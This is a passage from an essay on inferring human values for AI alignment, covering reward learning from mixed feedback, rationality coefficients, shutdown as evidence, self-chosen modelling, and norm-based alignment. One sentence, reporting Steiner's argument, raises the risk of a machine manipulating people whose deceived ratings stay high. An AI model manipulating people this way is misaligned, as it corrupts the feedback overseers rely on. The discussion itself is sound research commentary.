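Jeon and colleagues suggest treating each piece of behaviour as a choice from its own list of options, with its own β, and multiplying the probabilities. The main argument for combining evidence this way is that different kinds of evidence leave out different information. A demonstration shows only that one route is better than others from the same starting point, whereas a comparison can involve any two routes. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can therefore leave less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations or corrections.

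In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) had a program learn one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. In three small grid worlds, the program scored between 95 and 100 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly the best possible. No single kind of feedback did as well in any of the three, but in Lunar Lander demonstrations alone did better than the combination.

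The researchers then made the simulated feedback less reliable than the program assumed. In two of the grid worlds, the program kept at least 90 per cent of its performance when only the comparisons, ratings or stops were less reliable. When the demonstrations were less reliable, performance fell to between 38 and 50 per cent of normal, although the program had one demonstration alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. This is discouraging for value inference because demonstrations are the closest of the four to ordinary behaviour.

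In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) explain why such errors matter. Suppose Ana slips and takes something worth 2 less to her than the best option. Under her true reward function, the Boltzmann formula gives that slip a probability of at most 0.14 if β is 1, and at most 0.00005 if β is 5. An observer who overestimates her reliability will therefore reject her true reward function because of one mistake, while underestimating her reliability does less harm. Ghosal and colleagues recommend measuring β separately for each kind of feedback, by giving people tasks whose rewards the researchers know.

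Suppose such a test gives a β of 0.2 for Ana's picks during phone calls and 1 for her shopping. Ten picks and ten shopping trips then imply that she values fruit about 1 more than chocolate, instead of valuing them equally. This is believable, but the model also predicts that she will take chocolate from the bowl 45 per cent of the time, when she really takes it 80 per cent of the time, because it treats a steady habit as random noise. Ghosal and colleagues found that a measured β improved inference even when people's errors were systematic, so the method may still be useful, but it doesn't explain why she reaches for chocolate.

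Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, given the reward function. Jeon and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when people can choose what kind of feedback to give, because that choice is also evidence about the reward function. They call it a meta-choice and apply the Boltzmann formula to it, with a separate coefficient β₀.

For example, someone watching a robot approach some lava can push it onto another path or switch it off. Switching it off is worth 0, and the best available push is worth 2 if lava does little harm and −2 if it does a lot. With β₀ at 1, the person switches the robot off with probability 0.12 if lava does little harm and 0.88 if it does a lot. Switching the robot off instead of pushing it is therefore evidence, by about 7 to 1, that lava does a lot of harm.

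In simulations, robots that allowed for the meta-choice learned more than robots that ignored it. But if the person grabbed the switch without considering a push, β₀ is zero and the robot can learn nothing from the decision. Robots that wrongly assumed the person had considered both options made much worse inferences. Similarly, if Ana never edits her assistant's shopping list, the assistant might conclude that she approves of it when she has only forgotten that she can change it.

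A more basic objection is that combining evidence doesn't remove errors common to all of it. Suppose Ana buys a cereal bar, picks it from the bowl, rates it highly and recommends it to a friend. She does each of these with probability 0.8 if she would still want the bar knowing exactly what was in it, and 0.2 if she wouldn't. All four actions together are then 256 times as likely if she would still want it as if she wouldn't. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that she wrongly believes the bar is low in sugar, and that this belief would make her do each with probability 0.8 either way. The ratio then falls below 10, and more evidence of the same kind can never raise it above 10.

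Baur and colleagues' test doesn't address this problem, because a program generated all the feedback from one known reward function, and each kind of feedback had its own fault. More evidence helps with shared errors only if the model of the person allows for them. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives some reason for optimism. Its worst-case proof is as discouraging as Skalse and Abate's, but in its experiments the inferred reward consistently got better as the model of the person improved.

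### Let people say how to interpret them

Steiner, who denies that anyone has a single set of true values, wants machines to model people as they wish to be modelled. His *New year, new research agenda post* sketches how this might work. A machine starts with a huge variety of predictive models of the world, each including a claim about what a person values. It scores the models by initial rules, such as favouring simple models that predict well. It then uses the best models to infer what the person wants, including how they want to be modelled. Finally, it adjusts the rules a little to respect those wishes and repeats the process.

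In Steiner's example, a smoker's desire for cigarettes predicts his behaviour well, but he wants anyone modelling him to treat that desire as an addiction. After enough rounds, models that treated the desire this way would score higher, even if they predicted his behaviour no better.

This gives the person some say in a decision that other methods leave to the designer. Steiner points out that in cooperative IRL, a type of assistance game, the designer has to specify which events are the human's actions. If the specification is wrong, the robot will learn the values of whatever else the specification picks out. He also argues that it is hard to keep a machine from manipulating people unless it knows which of their revealed preferences they would disown, since deceived people may rate the result highly.

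One objection is that this is circular, because the machine must interpret Ana's behaviour to find out how she wants to be modelled, and interpreting it already requires a model of her. Steiner admits in *Goodhart* that his approach is self-referential, but accepts this. If there are no true values to discover, we can only compare one reasonable way of inferring values with another, and he thinks we need no deep justification for wanting a machine to reason about us in a particular way.

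This is a fair answer to the charge that the method is illegitimate, since people also revise their views of themselves using the views they already have. But two machines with different starting rules can still reach different results and have no reason to change their rules. Suppose Ana says, "Don't count what I eat on the phone." A machine that initially counts speech as evidence will learn to discount those picks and infer that she prefers fruit by 1.39. A machine that counts only picks and purchases will never learn of her wish and will keep inferring that she is indifferent.

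Steiner's sketch also assumes unlimited computing power, and he calls its missing steps "miracles". One problem he lists is how simple a machine's starting point can be while still allowing it to learn that it should be learning about humans.

### Aim at norms instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should treat preferences as evidence, not as its target. They want each system to meet standards that suit its role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should, like a good human assistant, admit uncertainty about what people want, help them with hard choices without choosing for them, put their values ahead of their immediate requests when the two conflict, and refuse to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the raters who train language models already work somewhat like this,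 because they mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they want it for themselves.

This approach is attractive because an assistant can behave well without settling every question about someone's preferences. It can ask Ana what she wants in the bowl without deciding whether she prefers chocolate or fruit. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn its user's preferences. To give Ana's values priority over her immediate requests, it must also decide which of her words and actions express her values.

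Deciding what counts as agreeing to a norm is also difficult. Suppose Ana's office adopts a rule that assistants should stock whatever people take most often, and she keeps using her assistant. She may support the rule, or she may never have read it. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) distinguishes following a norm from endorsing it, and suggests that people can use their values to judge the outcomes a norm requires or permits. To find out whether Ana endorses the rule, we would therefore need to know something about her values, which we were trying to avoid inferring from her behaviour.

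If people haven't agreed on a norm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using one that they would agree to. This requires predicting what each person would accept. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which develops a similar approach, assumes that agreements aim at mutual benefit and defines benefit by people's preferences or welfare. Preferences are therefore again part of the test for a good norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a more demanding test, that nobody could reasonably reject the norm, but somebody then has to judge what is reasonable. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that social science can clarify which norms people have but can't determine which of them should govern an AI system.

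Real agreement isn't always enough either. *Position* (2026) objects that if the negotiators have harmful values, the procedure may endorse those values. It proposes minimum objective standards that nobody can negotiate away, and accepts that these would rule out a vast array of actual human preferences.

Aiming at norms therefore doesn't avoid the problem, but it may make it easier to solve. Ana's office could openly debate a rule about snacks and vote on it, and everyone would know that their vote counted as an action. Nobody would have to classify thousands of reaches into a bowl. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people are far more likely to agree on standards for particular systems than on a way of ranking every possible outcome.

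### Values that no action has shown

People also care about many things that they have never had a chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never run away from one, so no record of his behaviour shows this preference. This gap matters little for a program that only picks the next song, but it is serious for an AI that could introduce new technologies or cause disasters that nobody has lived through. Even with more kinds of evidence, the record will still leave out most of what people care about.

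de Font-Reaulx proposes inferring values from other values. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom because we assume that he wants to stay healthy. The value of an outcome *o* is then

V(o) = r(o) + Σ [expected value from x if o happens − expected value from x if o doesn't happen]

Here r(o) is the value of *o* for its own sake, and the sum covers every outcome x that the person believes *o* would affect. Suppose a sting is worth −50 to someone, and he thinks a scorpion in the bedroom would raise his chance of being stung from 0 to 20 per cent. If he has no other feelings about scorpions, having one there is worth −10 to him. Ordinary IRL does not model this reasoning. From someone getting a flu vaccine, it might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, but not that she wants to avoid flu.

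This seems a good way to predict that people would dislike an unfamiliar catastrophe, since almost any plausible set of basic values leads to that answer. It works less well when the evidence about someone's basic values conflicts, because the choice of which actions to count then affects predictions about things the person has never faced. Suppose a new drug stops people from enjoying chocolate. Going by what Ana told her doctor, she would probably welcome the drug because it would help her eat less sugar, but going by what she takes from the bowl, it would deprive her of something she enjoys.

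Steiner would prefer a machine to avoid situations where reasonable models of a person disagree. A reader of *Goodhart* objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if we want AI to invent new technologies. Once the drug exists, an assistant that never mentions it to Ana has also made a choice for her.
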